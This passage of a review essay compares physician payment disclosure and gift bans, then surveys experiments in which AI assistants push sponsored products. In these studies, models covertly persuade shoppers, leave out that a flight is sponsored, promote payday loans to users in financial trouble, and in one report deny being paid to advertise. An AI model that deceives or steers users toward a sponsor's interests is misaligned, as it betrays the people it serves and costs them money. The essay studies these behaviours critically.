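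Results for surgeons are harder to interpret. Makers of hip and knee implants had to disclose their payments after a 2007 settlement, years before the national law applied to everyone. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* used these companies as a comparison group. It found that the number of general payments rose after the law, mainly because of food and drink, while their median value fell. Research payments did not change. The researchers took the lower median as a sign that transparency may be reducing undue influence, but extra lunches would lower the median even if no other payment changed. For example, a surgeon who receives payments of $20, $500 and $1,000 has a median payment of $500. Two additional $20 lunches would lower the median to $20, although the surgeon would receive more money in total.

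The effect of a disclosure law seems to depend heavily on its details. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, compared four states that had their own laws with similar states that had none. After the federal law took effect, travel payments fell 44% more in Maryland, which had no such law, than in Massachusetts. The researchers took this as a sign that the Massachusetts law had already reduced those payments. They found no clear effect of the laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia. Massachusetts named each recipient in a public database and fined companies up to $5,000 per violation. Maine published only totals, in PDF files, and West Virginia had no defined means of enforcement.

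However, the Massachusetts result is weak evidence that publishing payments reduces travel. It covers only two states over four years, and the state's law also banned gifts and restricted meals, so either the publication or the restrictions could have reduced travel.

### Prescribing after publication

Lower payments would matter little if doctors went on prescribing as before. Congress created a good test of whether public reporting changes prescribing when it extended reporting to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff from 2021. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications by advanced practice providers* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these staff with doctors, whose payments were already public, using data on 1.25 million prescribers and 10.1 billion Medicare claims.

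Publishing the payments raised the share of generic drugs in the newly covered staff's prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, or about one prescription in 435. Nadeem and colleagues consider this too small to matter clinically. The estimate is positive only after adjusting for the groups' different patients and earlier trends. Before adjustment, the generic share rose by 2.3 points among the newly covered staff, less than the 2.6-point rise among doctors. About 85% of the newly covered staff's prescriptions were already generic, which left limited room for improvement.

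Earlier studies of state laws had mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues, one found almost no effect on brand-name prescribing in Maine and West Virginia. In Massachusetts, one team found that prescriptions of both brand-name and generic drugs fell, and another found reductions mainly among doctors who had prescribed a lot of brand-name drugs. A reduction in bias from payments doesn't easily explain the fall in generic prescriptions, since companies rarely pay doctors to promote generics.

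### Patients rarely looked

*US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys in which fewer than 5% of American adults knew about payments to their own doctor or had used the Open Payments website. The researchers surveyed about 2,200 adults just before the first publication in 2014 and again two years later. They found that the programme had done little to improve awareness, according to Penn LDI, the lead researcher's institute.

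In the dot experiment, many advisers refused a conflict of interest because the person they advised would learn of their choice. Doctors have much less reason to refuse a free lunch from a drug company if their patients never look at the payments database.

Patients' trust in their own doctors fell slightly after payments were published. Kanter and colleagues followed 1,388 people who kept the same doctor, and compared states where payments became public for the first time with three states that had published them earlier. On a scale from 5 to 25, trust started at 20.5 and fell by 0.56 points more in the states where publication was new. It fell whether or not people knew that their doctor had received payments. News reports about the best-paid doctors are a plausible cause. Only 144 of the people studied lived in the comparison states.

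If patients lose trust in doctors generally instead of learning which ones take payments, doctors who refuse every payment suffer as much as those who accept them all, so neither group has a reason to change. Kanter and Loewenstein (2019), in *Evaluating Open Payments*, suggest that insurers could help by showing patients each doctor's drug-company payments when they choose a doctor, or by setting up networks of doctors certified as taking no sponsored meals or speaking fees. Doctors could then gain patients by refusing payments.

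### Hospitals that limited sales visits

Between 2006 and 2012, many American teaching hospitals restricted visits by drug companies' sales representatives, which the industry calls detailing. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) examined these restrictions at 19 academic medical centres in five states. It compared prescribing by 2,126 doctors at those centres with prescribing by 24,593 similar doctors who had no such policy, before and after each centre changed its rules. The data covered 16.1 million prescriptions in eight classes of drug.

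Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The restrictions lowered that share by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison doctors, or about 17 of every 1,000 prescriptions in the class. This effect was statistically significant in six of the eight classes. The average share of drugs without sales visits rose by 0.84 points.

Eleven of the centres restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had a way to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed clearly at eight of these 11, but at only one of the eight centres that lacked at least one of those measures. If strictness made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The study can't show which of the three measures were responsible, because most of the centres where prescribing changed had adopted all three.

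*Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017) reports that none of the centres kept representatives out completely, and that the most common rule banned meals and other small gifts. Larkin thinks this suggests that the meals themselves influence doctors, since representatives could still visit and discuss their drugs. Enforcement may be just as important. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest policy.

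This is better evidence of influence than the studies of meals, because the hospital imposed the change on doctors whether or not they liked the promoted drugs. But it isn't a randomised trial, and a hospital that restricts sales visits may also start urging its doctors to prescribe generics. The study would then measure the combined effect.

### Gift bans and disclosure compared

Of these studies, only *Gifts and influence* (King and Bearman, 2017) measured bans and disclosure against the same outcome. It followed four new psychiatric drugs in 189 million prescriptions from 2005 to 2009. Some states banned most gifts to doctors, others made companies follow an industry code that limits gifts, and others required companies to report their spending. Most states had no rules. For each type of rule, the table shows how much lower the odds were that a doctor prescribed the new drug in a given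 month of its first year, compared with states without rules.

| New drug | Advantage over older drugs | Gift ban with disclosure | Gift limits | Disclosure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyvanse, for attention deficit disorder | Harder to abuse, lasts longer | 48% lower | 34% lower | 25% lower |
| Cymbalta, an antidepressant | Also treats pain | 39% lower | 37% lower | 6% lower (could be chance) |
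| Invega, an antipsychotic | Little or none | 40% lower | 31% lower | 18% lower |
| Pristiq, an antidepressant | Little or none | 83% lower | 29% lower | 25% lower |

Bans and gift limits both did better than disclosure for every drug. But the comparison is less fair to disclosure than it looks, because the three places in the last column, Maine, West Virginia and Washington DC, collected totals for each company and did not publish what individual doctors received. King and Bearman could not test Open Payments, a much stronger form of disclosure, because it didn't exist yet.

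The evidence for bans also has a weakness. The first column depends mostly on Minnesota, because Vermont banned all gifts only in 2009, the last year of the data. Minnesota had limited gifts to under $50 a year per company since the 1990s, before any of these drugs came to market, so King and Bearman couldn't compare prescribing before and after the limit. Minnesota's doctors may always have been slower to adopt expensive new drugs.

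The hospital study makes up for some of this because it measured prescribing before and after the rules changed. It found a 1.67-point effect on the share of individual promoted drugs. That is larger than the 0.23-point effect of publication that Nadeem and colleagues found on the share of all generics, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. Together, the studies suggest that restriction changes what doctors prescribe more than publication does. They don't rule out an effect from publication, particularly on doctors who take the largest sums.

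### Whether payments spread useful information

Defenders of these payments say that busy doctors learn about new drugs from the people who sell them. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that some prescribers named sales representatives as one of their main sources of information on new medicines. It also found slower uptake of new medicines where hospitals or states restricted marketing, which is a drawback if the new medicines are better than the old ones.

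If payments mostly brought doctors good information, paid doctors should prescribe fewer drugs that guidelines advise against. Mitchell and colleagues found no sign of this in any of their four groups when they compared each doctor's own prescribing over time, and they found the opposite for denosumab and nab-paclitaxel. Everything said at a sponsored dinner could be true, but they suggest that a doctor there is likely to hear that regulators approved denosumab for many cancers, and less likely to hear that it doesn't help at this stage of prostate cancer.

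Other research on cost and quality supports this, though it relies on simpler comparisons. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, a study of 667,278 doctors, found that those who received industry payments were more likely to prescribe expensive drugs with no apparent additional benefit. Some of these drugs combine two existing medicines in one pill, and their only advantage may be convenience.

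Gift bans might slow the adoption of useful drugs. Among the four psychiatric drugs, bans were associated with lower use of Vyvanse, which had real advantages, as well as Invega and Pristiq, which had few or none. King and Bearman found that doctors in states with bans learned about a relatively beneficial drug from colleagues instead, a source King and Bearman consider less biased. Those doctors still adopted Vyvanse more slowly. None of the four drugs was a breakthrough, so the study can't show whether a gift ban would delay a drug that saves lives.

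Gift bans appear to reduce the use of new drugs in general, and they can't be relied on to separate good drugs from bad ones. *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing of newly marketed psychotropic medications*, by King, Essick and colleagues, examined doctors who had trained under a gift ban. Their odds of choosing Vyvanse over older stimulants were 56% lower, and their odds of choosing Invega over older antipsychotics were 75% lower. The 83% figure for Pristiq seems to suggest that bans mainly hold back the least useful drugs, but this study found no clear effect on Pristiq.

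The defence is more convincing for payments that buy something other than a doctor's attention. Kanter and Loewenstein accept that some payments are fair compensation for expert advice and that others support research nobody else would fund. Research accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 2025 total, and the study of surgeons found no sign that publishing payments had discouraged it. A rule that banned sponsored meals and speaking fees would not affect most of this money.

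### Payment records as evidence

Open Payments has been most useful to people who investigate doctors. Cheng and colleagues report that the Justice Department has used the data in at least three significant cases. In one, the device maker Medtronic paid more than $9.2 million in 2020 to settle allegations that it improperly paid a neurosurgeon in South Dakota. Kanter and Loewenstein describe how journalists have used the database to find members of guideline committees and hospital boards who had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from industry, and prominent doctors who had failed to disclose such payments.

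Researchers have gained just as much from the database. DeJong and colleagues published their study of meals within two years of its opening, and the same-doctor comparison was possible only because each entry lists the doctor, company, drug and date. The annual totals per company that Maine and West Virginia reported would not have been enough for either study.

Kanter and Loewenstein warn that companies could also use the published data to refine their marketing, and that doctors who see what colleagues receive may feel entitled to the same. Their larger worry is that publication is cheap, and lawmakers who have adopted it may feel less pressure to do anything more effective.

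A similar register for AI assistants would have to list the merchant, the product, the date and the amount or rate of each payment. It would also have to include payments to companies that supply assistants with product listings, since Open Payments did not include what Purdue paid Practice Fusion for the pain alert. Researchers would also need the recommendations, which are easier to get than prescriptions because anyone can ask an assistant what to buy.

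## Experiments with people who shop through an AI assistant

In the laboratory experiments on disclosure, the biased adviser was a person. Researchers have since put a chatbot in that role and measured what people choose, what they notice and whether a label helps. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports the most informative work, two experiments that Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran in January and February 2026. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.

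### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

The 2,012 participants lived in the United States and regularly read e-books. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40 and picked one to receive after the study. Some used an ordinary search page, while others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

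Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books, and the software randomly marked one as sponsored. On the search page, two in ten books were sponsored. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed first, no label | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
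| Chat placement | Shown first, described neutrally, no label | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | The model promotes them strongly and never mentions sponsorship | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | The model promotes them strongly, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | The model promotes them while trying to avoid suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

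Participants who reported bias then picked out the books they thought the assistant had favoured. Detection accuracy is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with anyone who reported no bias scored as zero.

Putting sponsored books first had little effect. Persuasion raised the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over chat placement, so about one in three chose one because of what the model wrote. The five models did not differ significantly.

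The models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They also attached warnings to the other books or dismissed them in a flat phrase. These put-downs predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did, but the researchers didn't vary the tactics, so they can't say which ones worked. Outright false claims were rare, so a shopper who checked the facts would seldom have caught the assistant lying.

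Concealment made persuasion harder to notice but also weaker. Compared with chat placement, ordinary persuasion led 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book and 12 more to report bias. With concealed persuasion, those increases were 14 and 4. The models seem to have avoided suspicion mainly by persuading less. An operator might still choose concealment, since 14 extra sales per 100 shoppers is a lot.

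Participants who noticed bias in the persuasion condition were usually right about which books the model favoured. In the two placement conditions, those who reported bias did only somewhat better than guessing. People can also suspect payment where there is none. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) described widespread speculation in January about paid placements in ChatGPT's answers, weeks before OpenAI launched advertising there. User complaints, or a lack of them, are therefore not good evidence of whether an assistant is steering people.

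### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. About 33% kept it after using the search page, 30% after chat placement, and 38% or 39% in the three persuasion conditions. These differences could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search condition, but it fell by 3 percentage points after chat placement and by about 5 in each persuasion condition.

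Salvi and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the models created genuine conviction. That seems right, because people who felt pushed into a book they didn't want would have taken the dollar more often. But the choice between the book and a dollar is a poor measure of harm. A shopper is worse off if the sponsored book is worth less to them than the one they would otherwise have picked, and the test doesn't compare the two books. If the sponsored book is worth $3 to someone and the alternative $5, they will keep either one over the dollar, so the test misses the $2 loss. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the related point that a person's choice of product does not measure how much they benefit.

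The second decision is an imperfect measure too. Fewer people kept their book even after chat placement, where the model had described every book neutrally, so annoyance at the hidden sponsorship probably caused part of the drop.

The design also made serious harm unlikely. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and the whole catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade. Participants weren't spending their own money, and about two-thirds of them preferred a dollar to the book. Real sponsors are the sellers willing to pay most, and their products may be expensive, like fund B, so the same persuasion could cost users far more. But people may be harder to persuade when they are spending $1,000 on a laptop.

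The experimenters instructed the model in its system prompt to push sponsored books hard, and in the two undisclosed versions they added that users had agreed to be deceived. The results therefore show what an operator could achieve with a page of instructions, but not how many operators do this.

Each participant also shopped only once. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an experiment with 3,160 participants, an assistant covertly argued for one side on universal basic income, and the participants' views hardly moved. This gives some reason to doubt that the effects of a single session build up over time. The result is less reassuring for shopping, because the user only has to stay persuaded until they pay.

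### Why the label result is inconclusive

The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. This fall of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that labels do nothing. After correction for the number of comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Persuasion had added 34.4 points over chat placement, so a fall of 15.2 would remove 44% of its effect.

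Salvi and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a change of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They also ran the unlabelled condition in January and the labelled one in February, so the two groups may have differed slightly.

In the experiment, much of the effect remained even when participants saw labels. These participants chose sponsored books 29 percentage points more often than those in the chat placement condition, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

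Only 40% of the labelled group reported bias, although all of them had received the warning. Some probably overlooked the labels. Others may have seen them and still answered no, since the question was about "bias" and an openly labelled promotion may not seem biased.

More precise evidence comes from political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the disclosure differed:

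| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and their data showed that the AI label's effect was below that limit. This is evidence that the label made no practical difference, which a non-significant result alone would not be. The label gave people little new information, because at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

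The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim. A similar notice for shoppers might say that the operator has told the assistant to make sponsored books sound better than the rest. That would tell shoppers much more than the word "Sponsored", which reveals that a seller paid but not that the payment affects the wording. Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products but didn't show them its instructions.

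Other tests of warnings have produced conflicting results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning before the conversation cut persuasion by nearly half across two studies with 3,208 people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on 2,610 people who talked to a flattering chatbot. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Flattery may be harder to discount than an argument, or people may ignore a banner more easily than a notice they have to read first.

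Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to notices about intent, and that a notice is only as reliable as the operator who writes it. They argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit.

### Advertisements woven into answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested advertisements in ordinary conversations, where people may not be asking for a product. The researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and told 179 participants that the study was about its personality. Over about half an hour, participants completed tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then used the chatbot freely.

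One of the three groups saw no advertisements. For the other two, the system identified the topic of conversation, built a profile of the user, chose a relevant product and had the model work it into the answer. When an answer contained an advertisement, one of these two groups also saw a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

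Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. Some took the links for sources, which made the answers seem more credible. About half of the labelled group didn't notice the "Sponsored" link. Only four people clicked on it, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Answering such questions truthfully may therefore matter more than the design of the link.

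Participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more helpful and credible when they contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. Answers with labelled advertisements scored lower than those with unlabelled ones on every quality measured. Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences in ratings are weak evidence. Once participants learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative or intrusive. Similarly, in a survey of 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), the most common worry was whether they could still trust the answers.

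Advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers can also spoil work that has nothing to do with shopping. In one cover letter for a teaching job, the chatbot wrote that the applicant used the design service Canva to make classroom materials. A user who sent that letter would have been advertising Canva to an employer.

In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, Tang and Shin (2026) conclude that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. The study supports the claim that such ads can go unnoticed, but it didn't measure purchases, so it can't show how much the ads would have sold. The models are also old, and newer ones can probably blend in a product more smoothly.

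### Where users want the advertisement

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested where in an answer people prefer to see an advertisement. They took 258 real conversations, matched each with an advertisement of about 25 words, and inserted it at one of four places. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions two at a time, once with a "Sponsored" label and once without, and made 18,576 judgements in all.

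The table gives each position's score for overall preference. The four scores add up to 1, and each would be 0.25 if people had no preference.

| Position of the advertisement | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Without a label, annotators who had a preference favored the late position over the end by about five to four. With a label, they favored the end by about three to two.

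An operator that designs its product around user ratings would have reason to put unlabelled advertisements inside the answer, where users can mistake them for advice. If a rule required labels, the operator would have reason to move the advertisements to the end, where the annotators also said they would be most likely to click. A labelling rule could therefore encourage operators to separate advertisements from advice, even if the labels did little to change what people buy.

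The twelve annotators were a small and unusual group, and they reported what they would click on without having to buy anything. Ai and colleagues also kept the rest of the answer the same in every version, so their data can't show how payment might bias the advice itself.

### Which of these designs operators use

ChatGPT's advertisements most resemble the labelled advertisement after the answer. OpenAI goes further by putting them in a separate card, and says it keeps them away from the model that writes the reply. If so, the persuasion results don't apply to ChatGPT's answers, though they would if payments ever influenced the model's instructions.

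OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which businesses pay for, are closer to persuasion with a label. One important difference is that the user has clicked on the company's advertisement and knows who is selling, whereas the book buyers were consulting an assistant that seemed to be helping them choose among all the books.

If the developer of a shopping agent that uses Shopify's promoted products hides the commission data from the model, the agent resembles chat placement with a label added. If the developer leaves the data in and tells the model to favour products that pay a commission, the agent resembles labelled persuasion. Users would see the label that Shopify requires in both cases. In the book experiment, 27% of people chose a sponsored product when the descriptions were neutral and there was no label, and 56% did when there was persuasion and a label.

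None of these experiments compared a separate advertising card with paid wording inside the answer for the same products. The book experiment comes closest, and it suggests wording matters much more than position. No one has measured how much a separate card would sell or how often it would lead people to a worse product.

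## Tests of whether language models favour a sponsor

In the book experiment, the researchers ordered the chatbot to push sponsored titles hard. Researchers tested two much weaker interventions in 2026. In the first, the operator only mentions in the system prompt which airlines are sponsors, and a model that favours them is obeying that hint. In the second, the operator gives no instruction but lets an advertisement into the text the model reads before answering. If the model then favours the product because of the advertisement, it is being swayed, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

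### Two flights to Mumbai

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 23 models favour sponsors when prompted to. In their main test, the system prompt makes the model a booking assistant for a travel site, names three airlines that sponsor the site, and gently encourages the model to favour them. A user wants to fly to Mumbai. The options are two flights on similar schedules, one from a sponsor at $1,200 to $1,500 and one from another airline at $500 to $700. The user's job and circumstances suggest they are either well off or poor.

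In the April 2026 version, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. Most models recommended it less often to poor users, but eight of the 23 still did so more than half the time. Only two recommended it to poor users less than 30% of the time, which were Claude Opus 4.5 at 27% and Gemini 3 Pro at 0%. Results were similar with two other wordings of the system prompt.

Reasoning before answering raised the sponsored share by about 17 percentage points for well-off users. For poor users, the share fell by 9 points, which could be due to chance.

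The travel blog View from the Wing objected, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the test treats the lowest price as best for the user, when a rich traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline. That is a fair point about any single recommendation, but a preference for better airlines can't explain the whole result, because the researchers shuffled which airlines were sponsors. However, the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one, and a model might sometimes pick that flight for a rich traveller even without a sponsor. Researchers could measure how often this happens by running the same request without a sponsor.

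The objection does not apply when the user can't afford the expensive flight. Wu and colleagues also tested users who could afford only the cheaper flight, and the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, did so 82% of the time. When users could afford neither flight, the models' average rose to 31%.

### Interrupted purchases and payday loans

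In the second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. Such a user should be harder to steer, having already decided. The researchers also tested sponsors selling homework help, with a study assistant that could easily solve a maths problem itself, and sponsors selling payday loans (very expensive short-term loans), with an assistant advising someone in financial trouble.

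The table gives results for five models. The first three columns show results when the models reasoned before answering, and each gives two figures, for poor and well-off users. The second and third columns count only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Left out that it was sponsored | Promoted homework help | Promoted a payday lender |
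|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 38% / 35% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% | 84% / 81% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% | 74% / 65% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% / 31% | 11% / 16% | 83% / 96% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 25% | 0–1% |

(For Claude Opus 4.5, the text of the paper gives 28% and 50% in the first column, which doesn't match its own table.)

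The models misled users by omission, though they made no false statements about either flight. On average, the answers that raised the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time, mostly because of weaker models such as GPT-3.5, and left out the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 never praised the sponsored flight above the one the user wanted, but it didn't explain why it had mentioned the sponsored flight. View from the Wing points out that the users hadn't asked about sponsorship. They had no reason to ask, since they couldn't see the system prompt.

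The payday loan result is the most serious. The system prompt told the models to promote the lenders only when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the loans. Every other model tested recommended them more than 60% of the time, and some always did when they answered with little reasoning.

### A second team repeats the tests

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten models with downloadable weights and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. All ten open models favoured the sponsor more often with well-off users than with poor ones. The same was true in the original tests, where the averages were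 64.1% for well-off users and 48.6% for poor ones.

The open models promoted payday loans to the user in financial trouble in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues identified promotions by searching for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so an answer that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. They read 30 replies from their keyword counts and put the error below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to show that, because the true error rate could be nearly 10% even if all 30 had been counted correctly. With an error of that size, the models would still have promoted the loans in most trials, though perhaps not in nearly every one.

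### Wealth matters more than the commission

Both teams asked what makes a model favour the sponsor more or less. Wu and colleagues described each model's choice with a formula:

P(sponsored flight) = σ(α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s)

Here c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, and r is the operator's commission rate. σ converts any number into a probability. α is the model's baseline tendency to favour the sponsor, while β and γ measure how strongly the user's cost and the operator's income affect its choice.

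If the flights cost $1,300 and $600, the extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of a user with $5,000 but only 0.35% for a user with $200,000, so a model with a high β should protect the poorer user more. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% increases the operator's income from $13 to $260, which should influence a model with a high γ. Wu and colleagues found that most models responded to the user's cost, and that responses to the commission were weaker and less consistent.

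Maier and colleagues checked this with 1,200 trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often it recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Wealth moves the rate by nearly 80 points. The commission moves it by six at most, and not in a consistent direction.

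Maier and colleagues also report an α of 0.81 for this model, close to the 0.86 in the original. The pattern replicates well, but the exact number probably doesn't, because the two values seem to be on different scales. Their 0.81 is an input to σ and corresponds to a probability of 69%. In the original, the published values of α all lie between 0 and 1, and all three coefficients for Claude Opus 4.5 are zero. If those were also inputs to σ, Claude would have picked the sponsored flight half the time whatever the user's wealth. They look more like probabilities, in which case the comparison is between 69% and 86%.

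In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of paid advice, the adviser's bias grows with the gap between commissions. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that an airline was a sponsor changed its answers, but the amount the sponsor paid made hardly any difference. A cap on commissions would therefore do little to change such a model's answers directly, though it could change how hard the operator tries to influence them.

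### How the grading went wrong

A second language model, called a judge, classified these thousands of answers, most of which no person read. Maier and colleagues found that small mistakes in the software around the judge could reverse a conclusion. They made three such mistakes in their first attempt, which followed the description in the original paper.

The first was a limit of 64 tokens (roughly words or parts of words) on the judge's output. One judge used all 64 on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software labelled every answer "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the team expected about 65%.

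Another mistake made some of the tested models seem never to mention the sponsored flight. They returned their replies in a data field meant for reasoning and left the normal field empty, so the software saved a blank.

The last mistake was letting the judge read the tested model's private reasoning. That reasoning often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so the judge concluded that the model had told the user about the sponsorship. The concealment rate appeared to be 3%, compared with about 96% in the result the team was trying to reproduce. All three mistakes made the models look better than they were, and none caused the program to fail, so a team hoping to show that its assistant was unbiased might have had no reason to look for them.

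Even when the software works, the results depend on which model is the judge. On the same 1,000 replies from the open models, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o as judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. Their results differed even more on concealment. Maier and colleagues report GPT-4o's figures because Wu and colleagues had used that judge. The 46.9% is therefore a rough estimate. Differences between conditions graded by the same judge are more reliable, especially when they are large.

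### Asking for a table first

One such difference is the effect of what the user writes. Maier and colleagues added a short sentence to the user's request without changing the operator's system prompt.

| What the user adds | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
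| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The fall to 1.0% hardly depends on the choice of judge, since the rate was also below 2% with the other two. The fall was also larger than any reduction the operator achieved with GPT-4o. A system prompt instruction to act only for the customer reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced it to zero.

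The paper's title, "Just Ask for a Table", overstates the table's role. The sentence also includes a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that rule alone worked almost as well as the full sentence. Nobody tested a table without the rule. The rule is easy to state for two similar flights but much harder for laptops or insurance, where the cheapest acceptable product may be a poor choice and the user wants help deciding what is acceptable. Asking for a table is still sensible because it takes almost no effort and shows the user the prices.

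Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to do this, and they expect price-comparison services to limit what sponsors can charge. They accept that neither helps someone in financial distress who immediately takes out a recommended payday loan.

### Advertisements without instructions

Drug advertisements can be used to test whether a model favours a sponsor without being told to. *Ad-verse Effects*, by Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues, reports such a test and was published in The Lancet Digital Health on 11 November 2026. According to Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, the researchers gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case appeared either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled advertisement for one of the treatments. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent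 difference in the answers came from the advertisement.

Across 258,559 responses, the models chose a drug 35% of the time without an advertisement for it and 47.6% of the time with one. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), from a French medical blog, reports that in the main experiment the models chose among four drugs, and the advertisement described its product without asking anyone to recommend it. In four combinations of model and case, two of them involving dapagliflozin for heart failure, the share of responses choosing the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%.

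The advertisements mostly changed which drug the models recommended when all the options were medically acceptable. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or unsuitable drugs. Bias toward one acceptable drug over another does little harm to each patient. The harm to a health system could still be large if the advertised drug costs much more than its rivals, but the study didn't measure costs or what doctors and patients did with the advice.

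When the models explained their choice in free text, answers that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers. Only 29.9% of the answers mentioned the advertisement, even though a label identified the text as paid for.

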